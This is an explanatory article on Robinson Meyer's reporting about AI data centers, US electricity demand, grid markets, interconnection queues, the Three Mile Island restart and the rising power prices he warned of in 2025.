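# Robinson Meyer on AI data centers, electricity demand and the energy limits of AI growth

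## Robinson Meyer's work and how the US power system meets new demand

Robinson Meyer is an American journalist who covers energy and climate change. He is the founding executive editor of Heatmap News, a digital news company that covers the shift away from fossil fuels, and he hosts its podcast, *Shift Key with Robinson Meyer*. Since 2023 he has followed the growth of data centers, the buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence, and has asked whether the United States can supply the electricity they need. In a November 2026 episode of the podcast, he recalled that a 2024 interview with the energy and computing expert Jonathan Koomey had given him reasons to doubt that AI would soon become a major source of energy demand. By the time of that episode, he was treating AI as a major source of demand.

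### From The Atlantic to Heatmap

Meyer joined The Atlantic in 2013 as an associate editor and left in December 2022, as Ahmed reported in *Atlantic staff writer Meyer departs* (2022). He covered technology at first, but by the end of 2020 he had spent about four years on climate and environmental policy, according to Policy Punchline's *How Four Young Journalists Outdid the CDC* (2020). In March 2020, he and several colleagues started the COVID Tracking Project, in which volunteers gathered case and death counts from the states when national figures were scarce. Heatmap's Electricity Price Hub, a 2026 database of local power prices, is a similar sort of project.

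Heatmap launched in March 2023 with Meyer as executive editor. He is also a contributing Opinion writer at The New York Times, according to Climate One's *Robinson Meyer*. Heatmap (2024) announced the show Shift Key that February, hosted by Meyer and Jesse Jenkins, a professor of energy systems engineering at Princeton University. Jenkins provides much of the show's technical explanation. Meyer told listeners in Heatmap's *What Is a Watt?* (2025) that he had studied music and had no technical background, and he played the student in that summer's series on the grid. By March 2026, Heatmap described Jenkins as an "occasional guest cohost".

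Heatmap has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a service, Heatmap Pro, that tracks local opposition to data centers and clean energy projects. Its journalists use the same data in articles such as *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*. ON.energy, which sells power equipment for data centers, has also sponsored Shift Key, though Heatmap says that sponsors don't control the questions or the final edit.

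### Fifteen years of flat demand

US electricity demand rose just 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, then about 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, according to *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics agency. The population and the economy also grew in the flat years, but greater efficiency and a shift from manufacturing to services, which tend to use less energy, offset that growth, according to EIA's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025).

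Meyer's own explanation centers on light bulbs. An incandescent bulb draws about 60 watts and an LED about 10, so each replacement freed about 50 watts for other uses. By 2025, most of the switch to LEDs was complete. Meyer offered this as his understanding and invited Jenkins to correct it. It fits the EIA's account, though lighting is only one of the efficiency gains involved.

The EIA names data centers as the main driver of load growth, meaning a rise in the electricity that customers draw from the grid, with industry also contributing. Homes added to it in 2025, when EIA data show residential sales up 2.2%, compared with 2.9% for the commercial sector, which includes data centers, and 0.7% for industry. But residential sales in a single year depend heavily on the weather, so the 2.2% rise is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

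### What one gigawatt means

Data centers are usually measured in gigawatts, and national electricity use in terawatt-hours. A watt is a rate, like the flow from a faucet, while a watt-hour is an amount, like the water in the tub. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

A data center that draws 1 GW continuously for a year, or 8,760 hours, uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, which is 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The average residential customer bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours in 2022, according to EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?*, so the data center uses as much electricity as about 812,000 homes. The equivalent is about 593,000 homes at Louisiana's high household use and 1.4 million at Hawaii's low use, which is why Jenkins advises treating such conversions as round numbers. A real data center also draws less than its maximum for part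 of the time. At an average of 80% of its rating, the same data center would use 7 TWh.

The data center would account for 0.2% of the roughly 4,200 TWh of electricity Americans use each year, but it is large relative to the annual growth in demand. At the system's present size, growth of 0.1% a year adds roughly 4 TWh, about half of what one such data center would use, while growth of 1.7% adds about 71 TWh, equivalent to eight new data centers every year. Planners who had spent their careers with the lower growth rate had little practice in building for the higher one.

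### Who plans and who pays

The US power industry is organized in two ways. In much of the country, including most of the Southeast, one company holds a local monopoly and owns everything from the power plants to the wires. State regulators review its investments and let it recover the cost, plus a return, from ratepayers, the customers who pay its regulated prices. Other states restructured the industry after the energy crises of the 1970s, when, according to Heatmap, utilities kept building plants for demand that did not appear and customers paid for them. In those states, the utility keeps the wires, while independent companies build power plants at their own risk and sell into a wholesale market. Federal regulators oversee the large interstate wholesale markets, and states generally oversee the retail bill.

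A regional grid operator runs the wholesale market and plans the high-voltage lines. The largest is PJM, which serves 67 million people. Its territory runs from Chicago to the Jersey Shore (Roberts, 2026, *What is PJM and why is everyone so mad about it?*).

The split matters for AI because it determines who loses money if a demand forecast is wrong. If a monopoly utility builds a gas plant for a data center that never opens, its ratepayers may have to keep paying for the plant, so the typical risk is overbuilding. An independent producer in PJM would bear that loss itself. It therefore has good reason to wait until it is sure of the demand, which can lead to too little being built. Ratepayers in restructured states may still have to pay for new power lines.

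### The two waiting lists

Before a new power plant can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to study whether it would overload any lines and then charge the developer for the necessary upgrades. Projects that have asked to connect wait in the interconnection queue. Jenkins said the process takes three to five years in Heatmap's *Why We're Worried About Electricity Prices* (2025), and Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* found waits of three to four years in the parts of PJM and Texas where data centers are multiplying.

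Large electricity customers also wait in a queue, which Meyer calls the queue "on the demand side". A data center developer joins it by filing a large-load request with a utility or grid operator. In New York, the queue held six projects totaling 1,045 megawatts in 2022. By July 2025, NYISO, the state's grid operator, counted 29 projects totaling nearly 6,055 megawatts. NYISO forecast that only about 2,500 to 4,000 megawatts of that would be on the system by 2035.

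Some of the gap comes from speculative requests for projects that have no tenant yet or have also applied elsewhere. The data center company Flexential often negotiates with several power providers at once to see which request succeeds first, according to Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue*. This is sensible for each company, but the combined requests make the list a poor forecast.

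Texas is the extreme case. Its grid operator, ERCOT, reported about 474 GW of large-load requests in June 2026, alongside 454.5 GW of proposed generation, according to DC Hub's *Interconnection queues*. The requests nearly equal the average power draw of the whole United States, about 480 GW (4,200 TWh spread over 8,760 hours), so the total cannot be read as a plan. The list of proposed plants cannot be read as one either, since developers abandon many of those too.

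### How prices form

Jenkins explained the energy market in Heatmap's *How Electricity Markets Work* (2025) with an example of three power plants. A nuclear plant, which has the cheapest fuel, covers the first 200 megawatts of demand. A coal plant covers demand from 200 to 450 megawatts, and a gas plant covers anything above that. The operator turns the plants on in that order, and the running cost of the last one needed sets the price for all of them. When demand is 400 megawatts, everyone pays the coal plant's price. If a data center adds 100 megawatts, everyone pays the gas plant's price, including existing households.

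Jenkins argues that paying the nuclear plant as much as the gas plant leads sellers to offer power at their true cost. If each seller received only its own bid, it would try to guess the highest bid that could still win, and wrong guesses would leave cheap plants idle. The margin above running costs also pays for staff, maintenance and the original investment.

The last plant needed to meet demand often burns gas, so gas prices quickly affect power prices. A typical efficient gas plant burns about seven million British thermal units (Btu) per megawatt-hour. Its fuel costs $28 per megawatt-hour when gas is $4 per million Btu, and $56 when gas is $8. Gas supplied 40% of US electricity in 2025, but Jenkins estimated that it sets PJM's price around two-thirds of the time, though he said he had not checked lately.

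Energy sales alone often fail to cover the cost of a plant that runs only on the hottest afternoons. PJM therefore also holds capacity auctions, which pay power plants in advance to be available at times of peak demand. It estimates the coming peak, adds a reserve of around 15%, and buys commitments for a single year, in principle about three years ahead. Plants that fail to run when called on face a large penalty. (Texas has no such auction. It lets energy prices climb instead, to about $9,000 per megawatt-hour in the 2021 winter storm, against a usual $50 or so.)

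While demand was flat, PJM had more plants than it needed and capacity cost $20 to $30 per megawatt per day. S&P Global's *Grid operator PJM juggles reforms* reported that in July 2026 the price reached the federally approved cap of $325, and PJM was still 6.8 GW short of its reliability requirement. The yearly cost of 1 GW of commitments thus rose from at most $11 million to about $119 million. As with energy, the higher price applies to capacity for both old and new customers.

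The auction is supposed to attract new plants. Jenkins objects that a high price three years out is of little use to a developer who may have to wait longer than that in the interconnection queue.

Changes in capacity prices take time to reach household bills. PJM's capacity years run from June to May, and a panelist at Brookings (2026) said data centers first affected bills through capacity prices on June 1, 2025. In New Jersey, the default service buys a third of its supply each year on three-year contracts, so the full effect takes three years to reach customers. It appears in the rate, which is the price per kilowatt-hour. The bill is the rate times the amount used, plus fixed charges, so a household can have a low rate and a high bill.

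More demand can lower rates as well as raise them. Jenkins estimates that fixed costs, such as wires and rarely used plants, make up about half of a retail bill. A new customer who draws power when demand is low helps pay these costs, so everyone else's rate can fall, but one who adds to peak demand may force the utility to build more. A data center that runs around the clock draws power at both times, and its net effect on rates depends on the local grid's spare capacity and on who pays for upgrades.

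### Delay, cost and ceiling

A binding constraint is the limit that actually holds growth back, so easing it would let more be built sooner. Grid engineers have an exact version of this idea, called the "shadow price." Power-market software calculates it for each limit on the system, as the amount total costs would change if that limit moved by one unit. When a power line has spare capacity, its shadow price is zero, because expanding the line would not lower costs. AI can use a great deal of energy without being limited by it, since AI companies also need chips, buildings, money and customers. If a company's chips will not arrive until 2028, a grid connection in 2027 will not speed it up, however scarce electricity may be.

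Energy could hold AI back in three ways, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. The mildest is delay, where a data center opens years later than its owner wanted. Flexential could once get power almost anywhere in the country within a year, but now asks utilities for plans that reach five to seven years ahead.

When power costs more, it is still available to anyone willing to pay. In March 2026, the EIA estimated the effect on prices if demand in the main data center regions grew 50% faster than forecast through 2027, with no additional power plants. PJM's average wholesale price in 2027 was $2.60 per megawatt-hour higher, or 4%. In Texas, which has few connections to neighboring grids, it was $37 higher, or 79%. A data center using 8.76 TWh a year would pay about $23 million more in PJM and $324 million more in Texas. Companies can also pay more to get power sooner, for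 instance by using power plants at the data center instead of waiting for the grid.

A ceiling would be a limit on the total AI computing that anyone could build, regardless of price or wait. Neither a long queue nor a high price proves there is one. PJM's 6.8 GW shortfall comes closer to proving it, but that is a gap in one year's reserves under a capped price, and PJM has other ways to fill it. The EIA concluded that most regions could absorb the faster growth it modeled, but its analysis stopped at 2027. It also projected especially high prices in Texas in late summer, when demand peaks, the wind drops and the operator has to use its most expensive generators.

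## Doubts about AI power forecasts and the first nuclear deals, 2023 to January 2025

Over about a year, American utilities nearly doubled their forecasts of how much additional power they would need by 2028, Plumer (2024) reported in *A new surge in power use is threatening U.S. climate goals*. He attributed the increase, as of March 2024, to data centers, new factories and electric vehicles. He also reported that utilities in Georgia, the Carolinas, Tennessee and Virginia were proposing dozens of gas plants over the next 15 years, and that a Kansas utility had put off closing a coal plant. The coal plant was meant to power a car-battery factory, so AI was not behind every such decision.

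Global forecasts varied widely. Crownhart (2024) reported in *AI Is an Energy Hog* that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that data centers, AI and cryptocurrency would together use between 160 and 590 TWh more in 2026 than in 2022. The agency expected world demand to grow by about 3,500 TWh over the same period, so computing would account for between 5% and 17% of the increase. Crownhart cautioned that AI's share of these figures was hard to separate out.

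Microsoft planned to spend $50 billion on data centers between July 2023 and June 2024. Yet in April 2024, Latitude Media published *Microsoft says Georgia may be overestimating data center load growth*.

That same month, Meyer and Jenkins asked in *A Skeptic's Take on AI and Energy Growth* whether AI would really overwhelm electricity markets, or whether the claim was "a sales pitch meant to build more gas plants". Their guest was Jonathan Koomey, an independent researcher who studies the energy use of information technology. In *I appeared on the Shift Key Podcast on April 3, 2024*, Koomey says the interview focused on load forecasts.

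### Koomey's case

Koomey had dealt with a similar scare 25 years earlier. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the digital economy would soon use half of the grid's power, under the headline "Dig more coal — the PCs are coming", as Wonkette's *Will AI Eated All The Electricity And Are We DOOMED?* recounts. Estimates from that year put information technology's share of US power use at up to 13%, but the real figure was about 3%. Koomey was on the team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, that debunked the forecast, according to Latitude Media.

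The inflated starting figure made the forecast look more plausible than it was. Computing's share of the grid has to grow about 14% a year to go from 13% to half in ten years, but about 32% a year if it starts from 3%.

Computing grew enormously after 1999, but it also became more efficient. Data centers' electricity use stayed roughly flat from 2005 to 2017, even as companies built many of them for services such as Facebook and Netflix, according to MIT Technology Review. Total US electricity demand stayed flat too, though much of the economy moved online. Data centers still used a modest share of US electricity when the AI boom began. Berkeley Lab put that share at 4.4% in 2023, including data centers that had nothing to do with AI, according to Fortune (2026).

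Koomey also distrusts the forecasters. He wrote in *If you think new electricity load growth is a crisis, think again* that there were many reasons to believe utilities were encouraging a sense of crisis for "self interested reasons based on data that are at best incomplete". A high forecast helps a monopoly utility justify a new gas plant, while a low one gives it nothing to build and exposes it to blame if the power runs short. The data are incomplete partly because a utility can't easily tell which large-load requests are speculative.

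The bias should be weaker where independent companies build power plants with their own money. Most of the gas proposals Plumer listed came from the Southeast, where monopoly utilities are common. That pattern fits Koomey's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a utility can profit from a forecast that is also correct.

Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, paid for the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), which Koomey co-wrote, and he acknowledged money for related work from Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD. These companies would have an easier time if regulators worried less about power use, whereas utilities benefit when regulators worry more.

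### When efficiency stops being enough

Koomey's argument from history depends on efficiency improving about as fast as computing grows. If the amount of computing doubles while each unit of computing takes half as much electricity, total use doesn't change. That is roughly what happened from 2005 to 2017. Then companies began filling data centers with power-hungry hardware for AI, and by 2023 data centers' electricity use had doubled, according to MIT Technology Review. That is an increase of about 12% a year, even after efficiency gains. So the pattern that had made the 1999 forecast wrong had already ended by the time Koomey spoke to Meyer.

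A small error in its assumptions can throw off a forecast of AI electricity use. Lovins (2025), a longtime advocate of energy efficiency, estimated that the efficiency of AI quadruples roughly every year. If AI computing also quadruples, electricity use stays flat. If computing grows 4.5 times instead, electricity use rises by 12.5%. Nobody can forecast either rate closely enough to tell those two cases apart several years ahead. Koomey and several coauthors made that point in a commentary in Nature and urged planners to work with scenarios because of the "deep uncertainty" about AI. Lovins concluded that the rush to build power supplies risked an overbuild costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

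Berkeley Lab also gives a wide range, projecting that data centers will use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028. The low end requires their share to grow about 9% a year from 2023, and the high end about 22%. Even the low end is well outside the pattern of 2005 to 2017. In 1999 the lab's measurements were the best evidence against alarm about electricity demand, but its later figures support a good part of the new alarm.

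Data centers can use a small share of the country's electricity and still account for much of the growth in demand. If they use 5% of the total and increase their use by 17% in a year, they add 0.85% to national demand, which is half of the 1.7% a year at which US demand grew from 2020 to 2025. Something similar happened in 2025, when data centers accounted for half of the growth in US demand, according to *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S.* (Bove, 2026). Koomey was right that data centers used little of the total, but their small share was a poor guide to how much the grid would have to add.

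Mills (2025) returned to the subject in written testimony to Congress, calling 2024 the year in which US demand growth "reverted to normal" and saying that planned power plants fell far short of what customers would soon need. His record on computing is a reason to check his numbers, but it doesn't prove that he is wrong this time.

### What Meyer concluded in 2024

That April, Meyer (2024) retold the 1999 episode himself in *Is AI Really About to Devour All Our Energy?* and warned that overblown predictions from policymakers, technology executives and the media could raise energy costs and make climate change worse. Wonkette later quoted a Heatmap article, apparently this one, as finding "surprisingly little evidence that AI, specifically, is driving surging electricity demand". The danger, in its words, was that the country would "build too much of the wrong kind" of power.

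The article took a narrower position than its headline suggests. It accepted that demand was growing, but questioned whether AI was the cause and whether anyone should treat the growth as an emergency. Plumer's list of causes, which included factories and electric cars as well as data centers, gave some support to that view. But evidence about AI specifically was lacking partly because the available figures combined it with cryptocurrency and ordinary computing, so nobody could tell from them whether AI was driving demand.

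The warning about overbuilding is better supported, at least for monopoly utilities. A gas plant can run for decades, so if it proves unnecessary, ratepayers must still pay for it and its owner has a reason to keep burning gas. Underbuilding also costs customers money, as it did in PJM when capacity prices rose.

Meyer still remembered Koomey's arguments in 2026, recalling "lots of very rational reasons to be skeptical" in Heatmap's *How AI Ate the American Economy*. Others at Heatmap also reported modest forecasts in the fall of 2024. Wonkette noted that an October article covered an IEA outlook in which data centers made up only about 10% of the growth in energy demand to 2030, well behind electric vehicles and cooling.

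### Microsoft and Three Mile Island

In September 2024, Microsoft made a commitment much firmer than a forecast. It agreed to buy power for 20 years from a closed nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the owner, Constellation Energy, said it would spend $1.6 billion to restart the plant by 2028, according to Morris (2024). The reactor can produce 835 megawatts, and Microsoft is the only contracted buyer, according to CSIS's *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable*. (It is not the reactor that partly melted down in 1979. That was Unit 2; Unit 1 went on running next to it until 2019.)

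Constellation had closed Unit 1 because it was losing money. The contract, known as a power purchase agreement, fixes that by guaranteeing a buyer at a set price. Microsoft pays that price whether the market price is higher or lower. OPB's *Artificial intelligence wants to go nuclear. Will it work?* (2024) explains that Constellation gives up possible windfalls in return for a predictable income, which let it invest in the restart.

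At full output all year, the reactor would produce about 7.3 TWh. Spread over 20 years of that output, the $1.6 billion repair cost is about $11 per megawatt-hour, before interest, fuel and staff. This is cheap for a large plant that can run around the clock, because the expensive parts already exist. Constellation's shares rose 14% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors expected the contract to be worth far more than the repairs would cost.

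The restart adds supply because the reactor would probably have stayed closed without Microsoft's contract. Its electricity goes into the PJM grid rather than down a private wire to Microsoft. A deal with a nuclear plant that is already running may help keep the plant open, but if it would have run anyway, the buyer only takes power that other customers were using. In April 2024, Clark and Duane (2024) examined deals with running plants in *What Happens When a Nuclear Plant and a Data Center Shack Up?*

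For other customers in PJM, the benefit also depends on what Microsoft would have done without the deal. The reactor eases strain on the grid if Microsoft would have built the same data centers anyway, but if the deal allowed it to build more, their demand could use all of the reactor's output.

John Parsons, an energy economist at MIT, took the first view in The Washington Post's *Three Mile Island owner seeks taxpayer backing for Microsoft AI deal*, arguing that everyone gains if Microsoft buys carbon-free power instead of coal power. Constellation wanted public support in addition to the Microsoft contract. With that support, taxpayers would carry some of the risk that Microsoft's guarantee had left with the company.

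Constellation has since moved the date forward. As of September 2026 it planned to restart the reactor in 2027, according to Energy Digital (2026).

The deal is better evidence about AI demand than a utility's forecast, because Microsoft has to pay even if its own expectations turn out wrong. It is weaker evidence of a power shortage, because Microsoft had reason to pay extra for nuclear power even where gas power was available. The company had promised in 2020 to bring its greenhouse gas emissions to zero or below by 2030, and they were still rising. The reactor is also small, at less than 0.2% of average US power draw.

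Closed reactors in good condition are scarce, and new ones take a decade or more. Argus Media reported that Google and Microsoft had also put large sums into small modular reactors, a proposed type that manufacturers would build in standard units. Technology companies were drawn to advanced nuclear power because they wanted clean electricity at all hours, according to Heatmap. The Department of Energy estimated that a fully decarbonized grid would need 700 to 900 GW of new plants able to provide it, about 1,000 times the output of the Three Mile Island reactor.

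President Joe Biden had promised to halve US greenhouse gas emissions and to get all of the country's electricity from pollution-free sources by 2035. The new gas plants that utilities wanted conflicted with both goals. White House officials were discussing AI's needs with technology leaders around the time of the Microsoft deal, according to GZERO Media's *The return of Three Mile Island*. Nuclear power was an obvious point of agreement, since it could supply the data centers without breaking the climate pledge. But a restart due in 2028 would come too late for utilities that expected to run short of power before then, which left gas in a strong position.

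### DeepSeek and cheaper AI

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that it said matched its American rivals with far less computing power and energy, according to Canary Media. Investors sold off shares in US utilities and Nvidia on January 27, Marshall reported in *'Game changer'?* (2025). One day of trading ended a yearlong rally in power companies, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's AI Model Just Upended the White-Hot US Power Market* (2025).

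The fall was steep because buyers of these shares had counted on AI demand. Investors had generally assumed premiums of more than $100 per megawatt-hour for nuclear power, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said, according to Argus Media. The analysts said greater efficiency might cast doubt on that assumption. Microsoft had already agreed on the price in Constellation's contract for Three Mile Island, so the risk fell on plant owners still seeking such contracts.

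The investors were making a simple version of Koomey's efficiency argument, that AI as a whole will need less electricity if each answer takes less. The counterargument is that people use AI more when it gets cheaper. Suppose a new model needs a tenth of the electricity per answer. Total electricity use would halve if people asked for five times as many answers, but it would double if they asked for twenty times as many.

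Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Mills relies on it in his 2025 testimony. Meyer's colleagues at Heatmap pointed out at the time that DeepSeek's low cost could attract new customers and create a great deal of new energy demand.

MacCarthy and Klaus (2025) found in *Why AI demand for energy will continue to increase* that seven months later, American companies were still committed to building more power supply and projections of AI's demand were still rising. The investors who sold in January had been too quick to assume that demand would fall. This is not a clean test of the paradox, because companies were already planning a huge expansion before DeepSeek, and total use could have grown without any response to lower costs.

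AI systems that carry out long tasks have also made the effect of efficiency harder to isolate. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, these systems take in more text than a chatbot does, use more computing to process it and produce longer outputs. They therefore use substantially more energy, and the extra computing each task requires can cancel out a gain in efficiency per unit of computing. Epoch estimated that by mid-2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. In the United States it used a few percent of all electricity, less than lighting.

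## Scarce supply, speculative projects and the warning about prices, February to December 2025

Meyer had asked in 2024 whether data centers would really need so much power, but by early 2025 he was asking what kept developers from getting it. In Heatmap's *What's Really Holding Back New Data Centers* (2025), released that March, he and Jenkins interviewed Peter Freed, who was Meta's director of energy strategy from 2014 to 2024 and now advises investors and companies on data centers and clean energy. The hosts asked him about the practical limits on construction, whether technology companies were running out of natural gas to burn, and whether AI might cause an accidental return to coal.

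### What delays a data center

Freed did not see electricity as the main obstacle. When he returned to the show in February 2026, he said he had always been confident in "the ability of the power sector, not necessarily the utility sector" to meet AI's needs, according to Heatmap. A developer who can't get a grid connection in time can buy generators and fuel from someone else, but the data center still needs transformers, circuit breakers and skilled electricians, all of which Freed said were hard to get.

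Grid connections were slow too. In some regions, developers had to wait as long as seven years to bring a data center or other large facility online, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*.

Developers turned to gas partly because data centers need power almost every minute of the year. The industry measures reliability in "nines", and five nines, or 99.999%, allows about five minutes without power in a year. Semafor's *Big gas turbine manufacturers aren’t ready to bet on the AI boom* (2025) noted that the grid was already strained, that wind and solar output varies, and that new nuclear plants are slow and expensive to build. Gas was the remaining option, so developers rushed to buy gas turbines, which burn the fuel to drive a generator.

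Some of the largest turbine makers were nonetheless holding back from a full-scale expansion, their executives told Semafor that March. The hosts of Shift Key explained that manufacturers wanted to avoid another boom and bust. A factory sized for the orders of 2025 could stand idle in 2032. The manufacturers' caution slightly supports the skeptics, since these companies would profit from an AI boom and still hesitated to bet on it. It is weak evidence because they also profit from scarcity, which lets them charge more for each turbine.

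Lead times for turbines grew to four years and sometimes longer, Latitude Media reported. US turbine orders reached 43 GW in 2025, a cyclical high, according to Power Magazine. If those turbines ran at half their capacity on average, they would produce about 188 TWh a year, enough to cover more than two and a half years of national demand growth at 1.7%. Some will replace old coal plants rather than meet new demand, and many will arrive only near the end of the decade. The turbine shortage is therefore good evidence that new supply will be delayed, but not that it will be permanently limited.

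### How one project becomes four

Freed told the hosts that speculators set the current boom apart from earlier ones. Meyer repeated the point in *The Electricity Affordability Crisis Is Coming* in July 2025, writing that for the first time, developers were buying sites and asking utilities for very large connections in the hope of finding a tenant later. Meyer later recalled Freed's description of "two guys in a pickup truck" who announced that they were data center developers and were immediately counted in the forecasts. Freed told Latitude Media that he had seen nothing like it in 15 years in and around the business.

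Filing a large-load request cost little. Freed and Allison Clements, a former member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, wrote that utilities usually had no formal queue for large customers, or at least no transparent one. They added that a project's place could depend on how much the state wanted it. Meyer wrote that in some places the queue was little more than an Excel file. PNNL, a federal research laboratory, also described the lack of a standard approach, though it relied partly on Freed and Clements for this.

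Suppose a developer plans a single 1 GW data center and asks four utilities for power. Each utility records 1 GW of demand, so their combined total is 4 GW. With a 15% reserve, the four utilities would together plan for 4.6 GW of power plants, when the data center needs only 1.15 GW.

The utilities could allow for this by counting only a quarter of each request. The combined forecast would then be correct, at 1 GW, but all four local forecasts would be wrong. The utility that won the project would be 0.75 GW short, and the other three would each have planned for 0.25 GW too much. Better national statistics can't solve this problem, because a utility needs to know whether the data center is coming to its own territory.

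Freed and Clements considered it sensible for a company that intends to build one data center to compare a handful of sites. To distinguish such companies from speculators, who build nothing if they never find a tenant, Freed and Clements proposed fees that rise as a project advances and eventually reach millions of dollars rather than thousands. They also wanted developers to show a track record or put down money on equipment, and utilities to publish their queues and remove stalled projects.

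By February 2026, Freed thought perhaps 10% of the proposed projects would become fully built data center campuses. Even a tenth of the 474 GW requested in Texas would be 47 GW, about a tenth of the average US power draw.

### The July 2025 warning

In his July article, Meyer turned from the size of the forecasts to the country's ability to meet them. He wrote that "virtually every trend is setting us up for electricity price spikes" and cited several of them.

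Meyer cited an EIA projection that electricity use would grow 1.7% a year over the next few years, up from 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2020. He expected the new demand to come from data centers, factories, electric vehicles and a larger population.

New gas plants could not fill the gap quickly, because buyers had already claimed virtually all new utility-scale turbines until the end of the decade. Plants would also face more competition for gas from exporters, as companies were on course to double North America's capacity to export liquefied natural gas between 2024 and 2028. In Heatmap's July 30 episode, the hosts said that the United States exported 10% to 12% of its gas production in 2024, and that terminals already under construction could raise that share by another ten percentage points.

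Grid equipment was also getting more expensive. President Donald Trump's tariffs and uncertainty around trade had pushed up the price of copper and steel, which utilities need for wires, towers and transformers. Utilities pass these higher costs on to ratepayers.

Prices had already begun to rise. Utilities had requested or received permission to raise customers' bills by $29 billion so far that year, according to PowerLines, an advocacy group that Meyer cited. This was more than twice the amount approved by the same point in 2024. Americans use roughly 4,200 TWh a year, so $29 billion comes to about 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

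The July total combines increases that regulators had approved with requests they could still cut, so it overstates what customers had begun to pay. In Heatmap's *A New Look at Why Electricity Prices Have Gone Up* (2026), Meyer put all the increases utilities requested in 2025 at just over $28 billion. The July total was probably higher because it also counted approvals of earlier requests.

Meyer did not think any one of these trends guaranteed higher prices, but he argued that they all pointed in that direction. Cheap gas and better efficiency had kept the power system calm in the 2010s, and he expected neither to do so again.

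### From gas prices to household bills

Gas cost about $2.20 per million Btu in 2024, and the EIA expected it to reach $4.40 in 2026, according to the July 30 episode. That increase would raise an efficient gas plant's fuel cost from $15.40 to $30.80 per megawatt-hour.

Where a monopoly utility owns the power plants, customers pay the average cost of all of them. If gas supplies 40% of the electricity, the average cost rises by 40% of $15.40, or about $6.16 per megawatt-hour. An average household would pay about $66 more a year.

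Jenkins estimated that gas plants set everyone's price in PJM two-thirds of the time, so the average price there rises by two-thirds of $15.40, or $10.27. The same household would pay about $111 more, although it uses no more gas power than in the first case. The difference goes to the owners of nuclear, coal and other plants, whose costs have not changed.

The example leaves out any change in the price of coal and assumes that sellers eventually pass on the full increase. Under New Jersey's three-year contracts, only about a third of the increase, or $37, would reach the household in the first year.

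The hosts thought gas prices could also spike temporarily to $7 or $8, well above the EIA's central estimate, because drillers need time to find and open new wells. They did not expect a return to the $13 or more of the late 2000s, since shale drilling has made it much easier to expand production.

### Tax credits and the Grain Belt Express

Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act had just repealed many of the tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate law, including those for wind and solar. The podcast's hosts said that wind, solar and batteries made up more than 90% of the capacity the country was adding. They were the obvious alternative when developers could not get turbines for gas plants. Higher taxes on them would raise the cost of new supply, and doubts about which projects still qualified for the credits made it harder for developers to borrow from banks.

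Meyer cited an estimate from Princeton's REPEAT Project that the law would add $165 a year to Americans' electricity bills by the end of the decade. The increase could be hundreds of dollars a year by the mid-2030s. Jenkins, who leads the project, is Meyer's cohost, as the article disclosed. The estimate compares modeled bills with and without the law, so bills could still fall if gas became cheap.

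Meyer also argued that the law would enlarge the federal deficit, which would make it harder for the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. Power plants and transmission lines require a lot of borrowing at the start, so high rates would make both more expensive, whatever fuel the plants used.

Meyer's example of political risk was the Grain Belt Express, a planned 5 GW power line that would carry mainly wind and solar power from the Great Plains toward Chicago and the Midwest. In July 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright canceled a $4.9 billion federal loan guarantee for the project. Wright cited the responsible use of taxpayers' money, and Meyer added that Trump had asked Wright to cancel the guarantee. The developer, Invenergy, said it would look for other lenders, so the decision did not necessarily end the project. But other developers now had reason to fear losing federal support if their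 projects became unpopular with Republicans.

Meyer expected Democrats to blame the repeal for higher bills and promise to restore the credits. He thought restoring them might be worthwhile, but wrote that more solar and wind "will not on its own lower people's electricity bills". He wanted ideas for speeding up permits, reforming wholesale markets and building power plants. New York had an advantage over states that have to persuade private companies to build, because it owns a power authority. Governor Kathy Hochul had directed the authority to build a nuclear plant.

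Expensive electricity would also hurt climate policy. The main plan for cutting US emissions is to move cars, heating and some industry from fossil fuels to electricity, and people have less reason to switch when power costs more. Meyer said on the podcast that high prices might have one benefit, which is helping geothermal and nuclear plants find buyers.

### Meyer's case against his own warning

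Meyer considered how he could be wrong, starting with gas. US gas exports had grown from almost nothing in the late 2010s without a large rise in domestic prices, because drillers produced more, and they might do so again. On the podcast, he and Jenkins gave reasons to doubt this. Interest rates had been low in those years, investors had tolerated heavy spending on new wells, and drillers had not yet used up the best shale sites.

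Utilities might also run their aging coal plants more than they had planned. Meyer called this horrible for the climate but gave no reason to doubt that it would hold prices down. This may be the best of his counterarguments, because an existing coal plant doesn't need a new turbine or a place in the interconnection queue.

He then considered whether the demand would materialize. Speculators might be filing requests with several utilities at once, which would inflate forecasts in many states. If the AI boom cooled, many of those projects would disappear, and the remaining data centers might find ways to use less power.

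Meyer did not think this would be enough. He estimated that data centers accounted for 30% to 40% of the coming load growth. Removing 35%, the middle of that range, would cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.1%, still 11 times the old rate. Data centers actually contributed half of the growth in 2025, and removing that share would still leave about 0.85%. To eliminate most of the growth, Meyer also had to assume that the electric vehicle industry would shrink, companies would cancel factories and the economy would enter a mild recession.

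The hosts thought this required too many assumptions in a row, though they noted that the assumptions were linked. The links make the scenario more likely than it looks. Three independent events that each have a 30% chance will all happen only 2.7% of the time. But if one of the three is an AI bust that always causes the other two, all three will happen 30% of the time. Meyer was right that the scenario was gloomy for the economy, but that doesn't make it improbable.

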